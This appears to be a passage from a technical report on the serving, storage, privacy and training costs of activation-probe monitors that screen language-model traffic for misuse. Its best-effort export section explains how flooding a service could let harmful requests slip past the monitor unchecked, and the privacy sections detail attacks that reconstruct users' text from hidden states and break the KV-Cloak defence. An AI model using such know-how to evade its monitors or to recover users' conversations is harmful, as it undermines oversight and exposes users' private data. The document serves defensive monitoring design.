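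Small models can probably give up a lot of memory without losing much throughput. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) found that OPT-2.7B, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, came close to its maximum throughput with half of its KV cache. OPT-1.3B needed only 40%. Raising the batch size of OPT-2.7B from 1 to 256 increased throughput only 34 times, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, because the GPU spent most of each step reading keys and values, and every extra request added more of them to read.

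A later paper, *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2026), estimates that an operator serving OPT models could leave up to 55 GB of GPU memory unallocated with minimal loss of throughput. That is enough memory for several sets of lens matrices. But the OPT models are much smaller than the Llama-shaped model, whose weights alone fill two GPUs, so the result may not apply to it.

Long conversations can make memory scarce even for a small model. *DualDecoder* (2026) reports a long-context test in which an 8-billion-parameter model could serve only 4 requests at once, compared with 120 if the KV cache took no GPU memory. The paper reports a resulting loss of 72% of potential throughput, although the potential throughput was extrapolated, not measured. In that setting, a monitor that takes the last few gigabytes of memory could cut the batch from four requests to three.

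### When the memory is free

A monitor's memory use does not reduce performance if the engine would not have used that memory. This happens when too few users send requests to fill the pool, when the operator caps the batch to meet a latency target, or when throughput has already levelled off. For example, if the four-GPU server never holds more than 300,000 tokens at its busiest hour, reducing the pool from 403,000 to 370,000 tokens delays no users. The same monitor could cause delays a few months later if traffic grows.

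With prefix caching, the engine keeps the keys and values of finished requests in free parts of the pool until it needs the space, so memory that looks unused may still be useful. With a smaller pool, the engine discards these keys and values earlier and has to process more prompts again from the beginning. *LoomKV* found that goodput can fall sharply when caches outside the GPU become too small to keep prompts until their next use, and the same could happen with the cache on the GPU.

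Before building the monitor, an operator can test the effect of its memory use by shrinking the KV-cache pool by the number of tokens the monitor would displace and replaying a busy hour of traffic. If the share of prompts served from the cache, the number of removed requests, and goodput all stay the same, the monitor can use that memory without reducing serving performance at that level of traffic.

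## Moving and storing hidden states

A linear probe that runs on the GPU turns each 16,384-byte hidden state into a 4-byte score. If the monitor runs elsewhere, or the operator wants to keep hidden states for later, the full vectors have to be copied off the GPU. Current hardware can easily move one layer's hidden states, but storing them for a month can cost more than running the same text through the model again.

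### Scoring on the GPU or exporting

Suppose a service runs the Llama-shaped model on 10,000 tokens per second. Four GPUs could process about 11,000 tokens per second in prefill if each sustained 400 trillion FLOPs per second. At 10,000 tokens per second, one layer produces 164 MB of hidden states per second, and all 80 layers produce 13.1 GB. A monitor that outputs one score per token produces 40 KB per second.

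Data going to the host crosses a PCI Express (PCIe) link. An H100 uses 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0, which carry at most about 63 GB/s in each direction. A network link rated at 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 GB/s, and one rated at 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB/s. Real transfers run somewhat slower than these nominal limits.

| Data leaving the GPU at 10,000 tokens/s | Rate | Share of one PCIe 5.0 link | Share of a 100-gigabit network link |
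|---|---|---|---|
| One score per token | 40 KB/s | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 100 numbers per token | 2 MB/s | 0.003% | 0.016% |
| Hidden states, 1 layer | 164 MB/s | 0.26% | 1.3% |
| Hidden states, 43 layers | 7.0 GB/s | 11% | 56% |
| Hidden states, 80 layers | 13.1 GB/s | 21% | 105% |

Exporting all 80 layers uses a fifth of the bandwidth of one PCIe link but overloads a 100-gigabit network link. On a four-GPU server, each GPU normally has its own PCIe link, so if each one exports 20 layers, it sends only 3.3 GB/s. The network is more likely to run out of capacity, especially where many servers send data to the same place. If a hundred of these servers each export one layer to a central monitor, the monitor receives 16.4 GB/s.

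An operator can also split a probe between two machines. If the GPU multiplies the hidden state by the first matrix of an MLP probe of width 100 and exports the 100 resulting numbers, the data shrinks by a factor of 82, and the rest of the probe can run on another machine. The exported numbers are of little use to a different probe, though, so this doesn't help an operator who wants to train new monitors later.

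Small models produce more hidden-state data per second than large ones, because shrinking a model reduces the computation per token more than it reduces the size of the hidden states. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second, one GPU produces at most 3.7 GB/s from all layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-shaped model, and up to 6.6 GB/s from an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096. The tests of DMI-Lib used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they sent more data over the link per second than a test on a 70-billion-parameter model would.

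The share of the link that a monitor uses isn't enough to predict how much the model slows down. Yu and colleagues found that extra GPU work caused 71% of DMI-Lib's 1.4% overhead in prefill, and the transfer caused the other 29%. In decode, the transfer caused 67% of the 5.1% overhead. But they measured the last decode step, which includes the time needed to finish the remaining copies, so the transfer probably adds less to a typical step.

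### How DMI-Lib exports data

DMI-Lib passes captured data through a ring buffer. This is a fixed block of memory that one program fills from beginning to end and then fills again from the beginning, while another program removes the old data before it is overwritten. The engine can allocate this memory once, at startup, and never has to find space for individual tensors. Each capture then goes through these steps:

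1. Before the forward pass, the host lists the captures that are about to happen. For each one, it records the request, the range of tokens, and the shape and format of the data. It can do this in advance because the engine has already decided what the batch contains.
2. When the forward pass reaches a capture point, a GPU program copies the data into the ring buffer in GPU memory. The model continues with its next operation.
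3. After the copy, the same GPU program writes a 64-byte note into a second, much smaller ring that the CPU can read quickly. The note gives the position and length of the data and marks it as ready.
4. A CPU thread keeps checking the second ring. Once enough data is ready, or enough time has passed, it starts one combined transfer to the host. Combining transfers avoids the delay of starting and synchronising many small ones.
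5. The data arrives in pinned memory, which the operating system can't move, so the GPU can write to it directly. Pinned memory is limited, so another thread immediately copies the data to ordinary memory and frees the space.
6. The exporter matches the data with the next entry in the host's list, restores its shape, cuts it up by request and token, and sends it to a database.

The exporter attaches request identifiers to the hidden states after the hidden states have left the GPU, so the GPU never has to handle the identifiers or wait for the CPU to process them. The exporter matches hidden states to identifiers by their position in the list, so a missing, extra or out-of-order entry could attach one user's hidden states to another user's request.

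Steps 4 to 6 run at the same time on different pieces of data. If one of them is too slow, data backs up in the step before it, and eventually in the ring buffer. A slow database can therefore slow down the model, even when the PCIe link has spare capacity.

### When data arrives too fast

If the GPU keeps producing data faster than the exporter removes it, the operator has to capture less, pause the model, or lose some of the data.

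Choosing fewer capture points before the engine starts is the most direct way to capture less. DMI-Lib leaves unused points out of the recorded GPU operations, so they take no time. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9% depending on which points they enabled, while PyTorch hooks added 27.6% to 300.2%.

DMI-Lib has two policies for any overload that remains. Under the completeness policy, which is the default, the software checks the ring buffer before each forward pass. If the buffer is too full, the model pauses while the exporter empties it. This loses no data but delays every request in the batch.

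Under the best-effort policy, DMI-Lib stops capturing some requests so that the model can continue. Before each forward pass, the host writes a list of the requests to keep, and the GPU program copies only their rows. With the drop-recent strategy, DMI-Lib drops the newest requests first, because older ones are more likely to finish soon and leave a complete record. With the keep-by-pattern strategy, the operator gives a rule, such as a list of request identifiers or a prompt prefix, and DMI-Lib first drops the requests that don't match it.

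In Yu and colleagues' prefill-only test, overhead rose from 12.9–31.6% with a small set of capture points to 574.9–725.9% with all 325, so processing took about seven to eight times as long as without capture. Larger ring buffers only postponed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks had slightly higher overhead, at 807%.

The 325 capture points included attention patterns, which have one number for every pair of tokens in every attention head. The Llama-shaped model has 64 heads, so a 2,000-token prompt produces 512 MB of attention patterns per layer, compared with 33 MB of hidden states. A monitor that reads only hidden states is therefore unlikely to cause such severe overload.

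In one overloaded test, dropping requests reduced the prefill overhead from 692.0% to 55.8%. Yu and colleagues say this keeps the data within the link's bandwidth "without affecting inference", but prefill that takes 56% longer would be unacceptable in most services.

The best-effort policy is better suited to research and statistics than to misuse monitoring. If the monitor runs on the exported data, a dropped request goes unchecked. With drop-recent, an attacker who could flood the service with traffic might improve the chances of a harmful request getting through. The completeness policy avoids this gap, but the same flood would slow the service for everyone. An operator can avoid the problem by scoring every request on the GPU and exporting hidden states only for storage, where a few missing requests do less harm.

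### Storage volumes and prices

At one billion tokens a day, one layer of the Llama-shaped model produces 16.4 TB of hidden states, compared with about 4 GB of text. All 80 layers produce 1,310 TB. The four-GPU server in the earlier example would process 864 million tokens a day if it ran constantly at 10,000 tokens per second, so one billion tokens is slightly more than one such server can process in a day.

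Running the model at lower precision doesn't necessarily reduce them. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026), a paper on prefix caching, notes that hidden states stay at 16 bits even in a model whose weights take 8 bits each. The paper's own method needs stored hidden states to rebuild the fixed-size state of linear-attention layers, and it saves space by keeping them at only some layers and some tokens. The storage per token is

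layers kept × hidden size × 2 bytes × fraction of tokens kept.

For the Llama-shaped model, keeping one layer at every tenth token takes about 1.6 KB per token of text, or 1.6 TB a day.

For a research project, McKenzie and colleagues kept 413.69 GB of datasets and cached hidden states on Cloudflare R2, an online storage service, for less than $10 a month. This implies a price of at most 2.4 cents per GB per month. If an operator keeps one layer's hidden states for 30 days, the store grows to 492 TB and stays there as new data replaces expired data. At 2.4 cents per GB, this costs about $11,900 a month. Keeping all 80 layers takes 39 PB and costs about $950,000 a month, while storing the text for the same 30 days costs about $3.

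These are rough estimates. A large customer might get a lower price, and an operator with its own disks would have different costs. Fees for writing and reading the data could add to the bill.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) recorded how hidden states changed as 11 models reasoned through 1,500 problems, with five runs per problem for most models. They kept only five layers and every tenth token, but the archive still takes about 3 TB. Keeping every token would have taken about 30 TB, and keeping every token at every layer more than 200 TB. The Llama-shaped service would produce 3 TB from a single layer in less than four and a half hours.

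At the price above, that archive would cost about $73 a month to store. Most readers don't need it, because the researchers also published much smaller files of summary statistics that are enough to reproduce every table and figure. An operator who knows in advance which quantities matter can similarly compute them once and discard the hidden states.

Writing the data also takes time. Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on 640 requests, each with a 128-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and captured all hidden states and next-token scores. The run took 384.1 seconds without a database, 402.7 seconds with a database on disk, and 389.1 seconds with a database in memory. By their calculation, the disk database added 4.86% and the in-memory database added 1.31%. Their other performance tests kept the database in memory, so an operator who writes to disk should expect overheads a few percentage points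 higher than the ones they report.

The test also ran at a fairly low rate, about 1,000 tokens per second. Based on the model's dimensions, the hidden states alone came to roughly 0.2 GB/s. Storing one layer of the Llama-shaped model at 10,000 tokens per second requires a similar data rate, so a few per cent may be a fair guide there. Storing all 80 layers would require about 70 times the test's data rate, and the operator would need many disks working in parallel.

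### What to keep

An operator can save most of the space by storing something smaller than the full hidden states. The table assumes one billion tokens a day in 2,000-token conversations, 30-day retention and a storage price of 2.4 cents per GB per month.

| What the operator keeps | Size per conversation | Size after 30 days | Cost per month | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, 80 layers | 2.6 GB | 39 PB | $950,000 | Any new monitor that reads hidden states |
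| Every token, 1 layer | 33 MB | 492 TB | $11,900 | Any new probe on that layer |
| One averaged vector, 1 layer | 16 KB | 246 GB | $6 | New linear probes with mean pooling |
| One score per token | 8 KB | 120 GB | $3 | New thresholds and new ways of combining scores |
| One score per conversation | 4 bytes | 60 MB | under 1 cent | New thresholds |
| Text only | 8 KB | 120 GB | $3 | Any new monitor, after replay |

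An operator can retrain a mean-pooled linear probe on averaged vectors and get exactly the same result as with every token's vector, because the score of the average equals the average of the scores. A probe that takes a maximum or uses attention needs each token's vector.

Per-token probe scores take about as much space to store as the text. An operator could use them to tune an existing probe, for example by comparing how many alarms a moving average and a maximum would have raised last month. They can't be used to train a probe to detect something new.

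The operator can also keep full hidden states only for conversations that raise an alarm. If these make up 5.5% of traffic, as in the test by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, keeping one layer's hidden states for them would reduce the monthly bill from $11,900 to about $650. The server has to hold every conversation's hidden states until it's clear whether to keep them, but this doesn't take much memory. On the four-GPU server with a full KV cache of 403,000 tokens, one layer's hidden states take 6.6 GB of CPU memory.

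This approach biases the stored data, however, because it keeps conversations that the current probe scores as suspicious and so captures few examples of the misuse that the probe misses. An operator who wants to train a better probe also needs a random sample of the remaining traffic. Storing a 0.1% sample for one layer over 30 days would take about 490 GB and cost about $12 a month.

### Replaying the text

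An operator can store the text of a conversation instead of its hidden states, and regenerate the hidden states by running the text through the model again. The engine can process the whole conversation in prefill, including the answer that the model originally generated one token at a time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, used replay to study which parts of a long search an AI agent attends to. They ran 150 saved trajectories for each of three model and search-engine combinations through vLLM with hooks installed. In one prefill pass per trajectory, split into chunks, they collected the attention queries and keys for every token at eight or ten layers, then used these to calculate attention from each point where the model had started a new piece of reasoning.

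At 16 bits per number, the queries and keys for the two smaller models take about 82 KB per token, so a trajectory of 50,000 tokens produces about 4 GB. Saving this data for every agent that might be worth studying would take a lot of storage. With replay, researchers can decide later which trajectories and quantities they want.

Replay also keeps capture code out of the live service, so a separate copy of the model can use slow Python hooks without delaying users.

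For the Llama-shaped model, replaying a million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 0.097 GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOPs per second. That costs about $0.19 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Replaying a day's traffic of one billion tokens costs about $194, and replaying 30 days' traffic costs about $5,800. Storing one layer's hidden states from the same traffic for 30 days costs twice as much, so an operator could replay every conversation once a month for less than the cost of storage.

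Replay compares even more favourably if the monitor reads a middle layer. To regenerate the hidden states at layer 31, the operator only has to run the first 31 of the 80 layers, which takes 39% of the compute. These layers and the token embeddings take up about 56 GB, so they fit on a single 80 GB GPU. Replaying a million tokens then costs less than $0.08.

Storing hidden states rather than recomputing them makes more sense for very long conversations, because attention needs more compute per token as the context grows, while each token's hidden states take up the same space.

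### The break-even point

Storage has a fixed price for every token, whether or not anyone uses the hidden states again. Replay costs nothing until somebody needs them, but then the operator has to pay each time. Storing is cheaper when

p × v × t < k × r,

where p is the storage price per GB per month, v the volume in GB per million tokens, t the retention time in months, k the average number of times each token's hidden states are used again, and r the cost of replaying a million tokens. If nobody uses the hidden states more than once, k is simply the chance of reuse. The formula leaves out the cost of the text, which is very small, and the cost of capturing and exporting data from the live service, which makes storing slightly more expensive.

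The break-even value of k is p × v × t / r. With p = $0.024 and r = $0.19, it comes to the following:

| What the operator keeps | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, 80 layers | 5.4 | 38 | 163 |
| Every token, 1 layer | 0.07 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Every tenth token, 1 layer | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| One averaged vector per 2,000 tokens | 0.00003 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

Storing one layer for a week is cheaper than replay only if a given conversation has at least a 48% chance of being needed again. For a day, a 7% chance is enough. An averaged vector is worth keeping for a month even if only one in a thousand will ever be used. If replay stops at layer 31, all the break-even values are about 2.6 times as high for data from that layer.

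Replay compares better with storage on smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model of width 4,096 produces half as much data per layer as the Llama-shaped model but takes about a ninth of the compute to replay. If every conversation is used exactly once, storing one layer is cheaper than replaying it for up to 15 days on the Llama-shaped model, but for only about 3 days on the smaller one.

The values depend on the assumed prices and would fall by half at $4 per GPU-hour. If replay uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle overnight, it costs about as much as the electricity, and storing hidden states is rarely worthwhile.

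Even for conversations that raise an alarm, keeping hidden states for a month isn't clearly worthwhile. A second check usually follows within seconds or minutes, and a human reviewer reads the text. If the operator expects to use the hidden states only once more, for instance to test a new probe, replaying a month of these conversations (5.5% of traffic) would cost about $320, compared with $650 for storing one layer.

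Training uses the same data many times, so storing hidden states avoids recomputing them on each pass. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes for up to 200 passes over their data. Regenerating the hidden states for each pass would have required running the 70-billion-parameter model up to 200 times on every example. Instead, they computed the hidden states once on two H100 GPUs and trained the probes on a single, smaller A100. Yu and colleagues also stored hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter model and reused them to train models of three smaller sizes to imitate it.

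Even in training, an operator may not need to store a separate hidden state for every training step. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) studies this question for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break hidden states down into simpler features. If training needs N hidden states in total, it can go through a stored set of U hidden states N/U times. In every configuration that the paper tested, a set at least 8 times smaller than N was enough, and in some cases a set 64 times smaller. The ratio of the cost of generating new hidden states throughout to the cost of reusing a stored set is

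N × (G + A) / (U × G + N × A),

where G is the cost of generating one hidden state and A the cost of training on it. If generating costs 9 times as much as training and the set is reused 8 times, the ratio is 80/17, so reuse makes the whole process 4.7 times cheaper. A probe needs much less computation per hidden state than a sparse autoencoder, so its ratio would be closer to 8. The paper's estimate of how small the set can be may not carry over to probes, which have fewer parameters and need labelled data.

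Stored data can also be quicker to use. *Real Long-Term Memory for AI* (2026) reports that loading saved keys and values (the KV cache) from disk was 2.8–4.3 times as fast as recomputing them and took 8.8–12.3 times less GPU energy. On the Llama-shaped model, the KV cache takes 20 times as much space per token as one layer's hidden states, so loading hidden states should be faster still. The difference hardly matters for most monitoring, because replaying a 2,000-token conversation takes about 0.7 GPU-seconds, which is short compared with the time a reviewer needs to read it.

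### What replay requires

To allow replay, an operator has to keep the exact input to the model, including system instructions, tool results and any reasoning that the user didn't see. Storing token numbers is safer than storing text, because a later version of the software might split the text into tokens differently. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each number fits into 3 bytes, so token numbers take slightly less space than the text.

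To use an old probe, the operator also needs the model it was trained on. Storing 140 GB of old weights costs only about $3.40 a month, at 2.4 cents per GB. Keeping a working copy of the engine and its settings takes more effort, but different settings change the rounding and can slightly change the scores. The operator can replay text only while still allowed to keep it.

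## Privacy

Deleting the text of a conversation does little to protect privacy if the operator keeps its hidden states. Anyone with the model's weights and the hidden state of every token can usually reconstruct most of the text, and in small tests researchers have reconstructed all of it. A single probe score reveals much less. The privacy risk of an activation monitor therefore depends mainly on whether hidden states leave the accelerator and how long the operator keeps them.

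### Recovering text token by token

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could still give two prompts the same hidden state in a real model. The researchers compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same hidden state in any model they tested.

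The SIPIT algorithm recovers the input text if an attacker has the hidden state of every token at one layer. A token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so the attacker can try tokens from the vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose hidden state matches, and then do the same for each later position in turn. SIPIT uses gradients to order the tokens it tries.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from hidden states without an error. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes when trying tokens in random order. It also made no errors on ten-token prompts for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, taking about 2 and 9 minutes on average, respectively. The method provably tolerates inexact hidden states, as long as the error in each is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

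Nine minutes for ten tokens is slow, but an attacker with an efficient implementation could afford even an exhaustive search. On the Llama-shaped model, running one candidate token through the first 31 layers takes 54 billion FLOPs. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second, trying all 128,256 tokens for one position takes 17 seconds. A 2,000-token conversation would take just under ten GPU-hours, or about $19 at $2 per hour. An attacker who tried likely words first would pay much less.

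The attacker can also check whether the recovered text is correct. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates they checked. When they ran the recovered text through the model, the mismatch with the original hidden states was about ten orders of magnitude larger if the text contained an error than if it was correct. Most errors were in common function words, so content words were nearly always recovered correctly.

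### Deeper layers and hidden weights

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text is harder to recover from later layers. The attack searches for input vectors that reproduce the hidden states of the whole prompt, then replaces each vector with the nearest real token. The table gives the results for 479 short prompts on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of the attack's guesses that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100.

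| Layer | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 53% |
| 8 | 83 | 48% |
| 16 | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | 56 | 4% |

Middle layers, which probes usually read, still reveal most of the text. The attack works on long prompts and large models too. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, it recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 87. On Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 88 on descriptions of mental health problems. Many errors were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which do little to protect the writer's privacy.

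Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect the text behind stolen hidden states. Dong and colleagues also trained a small model to translate hidden states back into text, using pairs of the two but not the target model's weights. On Llama-3.3-70B, its best F1 scores were 91 for the mental health prompts and 60 for programming tasks, which differed more from its training data. An insider could easily collect such pairs. A thief who was also a customer might find their own conversations in the stolen data and use them as training pairs.

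An operator who archives old weights to replay text should therefore store them under separate access rights from any hidden states.

### One vector per conversation

Keeping only the last token's hidden state hides the prompt's wording better, but often leaves its subject recognisable. In principle that vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the exact prompt from it to future work.

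*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter that converts one last-token vector into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. The method recovered roughly half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. On Llama-3.1-8B, the word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, and recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32. On a smaller Llama model, the word-overlap score was 0.30 for 256 tokens, and common words such as "the" probably account for part of that. The topic score was still at least 0.68 out of 1.

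Training the adapter took seven hours on two GPUs, which comes to about $28 at the price above. Similar tools also have legitimate uses. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains an adapter and decoder of the same kind to help researchers interpret hidden states.

Earlier work recovered text from embeddings, the single vectors that search systems store for a passage. *PTP* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Morris and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly revises a guess until its embedding comes close to the target. Zhao and colleagues adapted this method to last-token vectors and compared it with their own. The adapted method did about as well on Wikipedia but much worse on clinical summaries, with an overlap score of 0.14 compared with 0.37. Even their own method sometimes invented clinical details, so a reconstruction can also attribute false facts to a patient.

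These attacks recover text from per-token or last-token vectors, so it is less certain how much an average of hidden states reveals. Averaging protects short requests least, since the average over one token is that token's hidden state. The wording of long requests is probably hard to recover, but the average must still contain the information the probe detects, or the probe wouldn't work.

### Scores and lens readouts

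A conversation score stored in 32 bits can't contain the conversation. Identifying a single token from the Llama vocabulary takes 17 bits, so the score is too small to store even two tokens.

A record of one score per token could reveal the text, since each score has 32 bits and identifying a token takes only 17. An attacker with the model and the probe could run the same search as SIPIT, comparing scores instead of hidden states. Many tokens would have similar scores, and rounding would hide small differences, but the attacker could use a language model to rule out implausible candidates. The studies above don't test this attack. Someone who suspects that a user sent a particular document could also run it through the model and check whether the scores match, which requires no search. An operator can reduce both risks by keeping only the final score or by rounding each token's score to a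 few levels.

Jacobian lens readouts are more revealing because they are designed to produce readable words. A log of the ten highest-ranked words at each token could disclose the subject of a conversation without any attack. Full sets of next-token scores, which some capture tools export along with hidden states, also leak text. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural passages of up to 17 tokens from these scores, on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

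### Noise, truncation and scrambling

Dong and colleagues tried degrading hidden states to prevent an attack from reconstructing the original text. They measured the damage to the model by its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits hardly hindered the attack. Randomly setting 70% of each hidden state to zero lowered accuracy close to the level of guessing, yet the reconstructed texts still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. Adding strong noise to the input stopped the attack but also lowered accuracy to the level of guessing.

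A monitor can tolerate more noise than this suggests, because it can work on a copy that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the operator adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the copy. The noise in the average score of a linear probe over n tokens is then

σ‖w‖ / √n,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector. Over 1,000 tokens, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 32, which doesn't help an attacker nearly as much in identifying individual tokens. However, a mean-pooled linear probe only needs the averaged vector, which probably reveals less than 1,000 noisy ones. A probe that looks for a short harmful passage does need each token's vector, but it averages over few tokens, so noise reduces its accuracy more.

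Truncation has a similar weakness. If the GPU exports only 100 numbers per token at 16 bits each, that is still 1,600 bits. An attacker who has the matrix that produced those numbers can apply it to each candidate token and look for a match.

Applying a secret rotation to the hidden states doesn't change a linear probe's scores if the operator rotates the probe's weights too. But an attacker who knows roughly 8,192 hidden states and their rotated versions can solve for the rotation, and one long conversation provides enough of these pairs.

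KV-Cloak is a defence for stored KV caches that combines secret matrices with random shuffling. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) repeats the KV-Cloak developers' claim that the defence reduces attackers' reconstructions to random noise with minimal overhead. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke KV-Cloak in *When Shuffling Fails*. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, but if the block repeats one token, its value vectors in the first layer are all the same. Shuffling then changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds, so there are only 16 distinguishable results. Comparing them reveals the secret matrices, which KV-Cloak reuses for other requests.

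On 3,000 real chat prompts, the attack recovered all the tokens in each block, though not their order. It also identified the correct password, card number or similar value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attacker needs read access to the stored cache and must submit a request under the same secrets as the victim. Yi and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption instead, which hides the data and detects any changes to it. An operator should protect stored hidden states in the same way.

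### Legal status and retention

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Conversations often contain names or belong to a named account, and the attacks above need only moderate computing power. An operator would therefore find it hard to argue that per-token hidden states are anonymous, and should handle them like the user's text.

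Nikolaou and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though theirs is a researchers' reading of the law, not a ruling. They contrast it with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerned training data, not what users type. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, which is also about trained models, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Per-token hidden states would usually fail a similar test.

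Article 5 of the GDPR requires an operator to collect personal data for specified purposes, limit it to what those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It sets no fixed time limit. The main reason to store hidden states from all 80 layers is that any future monitor could use them, which is a weak justification under these rules. Storing one layer for a week to retrain a particular probe is easier to justify.

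Contracts can be stricter. If an operator promises a customer not to retain any content, storing per-token hidden states would effectively break that promise. It is less clear whether storing scores would. Dong and colleagues give OpenAI as an example of a company that may run a safety classifier and use the resulting metadata instead of examining prompts directly, citing its 2024 enterprise privacy page. A contract should specify whether the operator keeps such scores, and for how long.

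### What the controls cost

Most privacy controls take little computing power but a fair amount of staff time. The table assumes the same service as before, at 10,000 tokens per second.

| Control | Main cost | Part of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and audits | Staff time to manage permissions and check access logs | Fixed |
| Encryption, at an assumed 2 GB/s per CPU core | 8% of a core for one layer, about 7 cores for 80 layers | Per token |
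| Deletion on request | An index of every copy, and one key per conversation | Per request |
| Separate retention periods | Setting up and testing automatic deletion | Fixed, with savings per token |
| Review by staff | Working time, and another person reading the text | Per alarm |
| Noise or truncation | Missed misuse and additional false alarms | Per alarm |

Hidden states are difficult to delete when copies exist in databases, backups and training sets. The operator can encrypt each conversation's hidden states with a separate key and delete the key on request, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable. With 32-byte keys and 500,000 conversations a day, a month's keys take up only 480 MB. The operator still has to find any unencrypted copies, such as those on a researcher's machine.

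Deleting stored activations sooner reduces both the storage bill and the privacy risk. If the operator keeps the text anyway, it can recompute the activations when needed by running the text through the model again, instead of storing and protecting them separately.

Isolating users from each other can raise serving costs. When users share a prefix cache, an attacker can guess part of another user's prompt and infer from a fast reply that the engine had already processed it. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that limiting reuse to one user's session prevents this but greatly reduces cache hits and increases memory use. Since this happens with or without a monitor, the added cost counts toward the monitor only if the operator restricts reuse because of it.

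### When a score exposes less than the text

A probe that runs on the accelerator and discards each hidden state after scoring it adds only a score, not another copy of the conversation. The engine already has the text and the KV cache in memory. According to earlier work summarised in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a provider can recover the prompt from the cache of a single layer.

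A text monitor can be almost as private as a probe if the same operator runs it on the same machines and keeps no logs. The probe has a clear advantage when the text would otherwise go to another company or to servers that more employees can access. Sending hidden states to an outside auditor instead of the text doesn't provide this advantage. Dong and colleagues give this kind of auditing as an example of how an attacker might obtain hidden states.

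The privacy advantage of a probe also depends on how many conversations it sends to a text monitor. At the rates that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured, the text monitor would process 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it. People would read 0.05% of traffic if they reviewed only the refusals. If the probe's threshold flagged 20% of harmless conversations, it would protect the privacy of far fewer users.

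Probe scores can be sensitive even when they reveal none of a conversation's wording. A high score from a self-harm probe, stored next to an account name, suggests something about that person's health, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Scores from ten probes for different kinds of misuse form a profile of each user that anyone with access can search without reading the conversations.

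The profile may also be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the conversations it was meant to detect and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. At those rates, if one conversation in 10,000 is of the target kind (an assumed rate), only about one flag in 230 is correct. If the operator has deleted the text, neither the user nor a reviewer can show that a flag was a mistake.

An operator who acts against accounts has a reason to keep the text of flagged conversations until the user has had time to appeal, and then to delete the text and the score together. The operator can choose a threshold without keeping individual records, because a histogram of last month's scores is enough to estimate how many alarms a different threshold would have raised.

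## Training, calibrating and refitting the monitor

The compute to train one probe can cost only a few dollars, but labelled examples, failed experiments and staff time cost far more. An operator has to collect labelled examples, run them through the model to record its hidden states, train the probe, choose a threshold, and then connect the probe to the serving software. The operator has to repeat much of this work after each model update, so some of the expense recurs.

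### Labelled examples

McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate about 8,000 short training texts in roughly three hours, with up to 100 requests running at once. They dropped examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and those whose label they could guess from a simple word count. Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind of traffic the probe would monitor improved it significantly. The synthetic data still helped when they had 256 such examples, so it makes sense to generate data first and then label a few dozen real conversations.

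Labels cost more when harmful requests look like legitimate ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used only 3,175 training examples, but cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the 1,928 short attack prompts among them. Assuming two minutes per prompt, this would take one expert about 64 hours.

The validation and test sets contained 68,296 prompts, about 21 times as many as the training set. Most didn't need an expert, because about 41,000 were harmless prompts, largely from ordinary traffic, and another 21,000 came from applying known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) to existing attack prompts.

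### Harvesting and training

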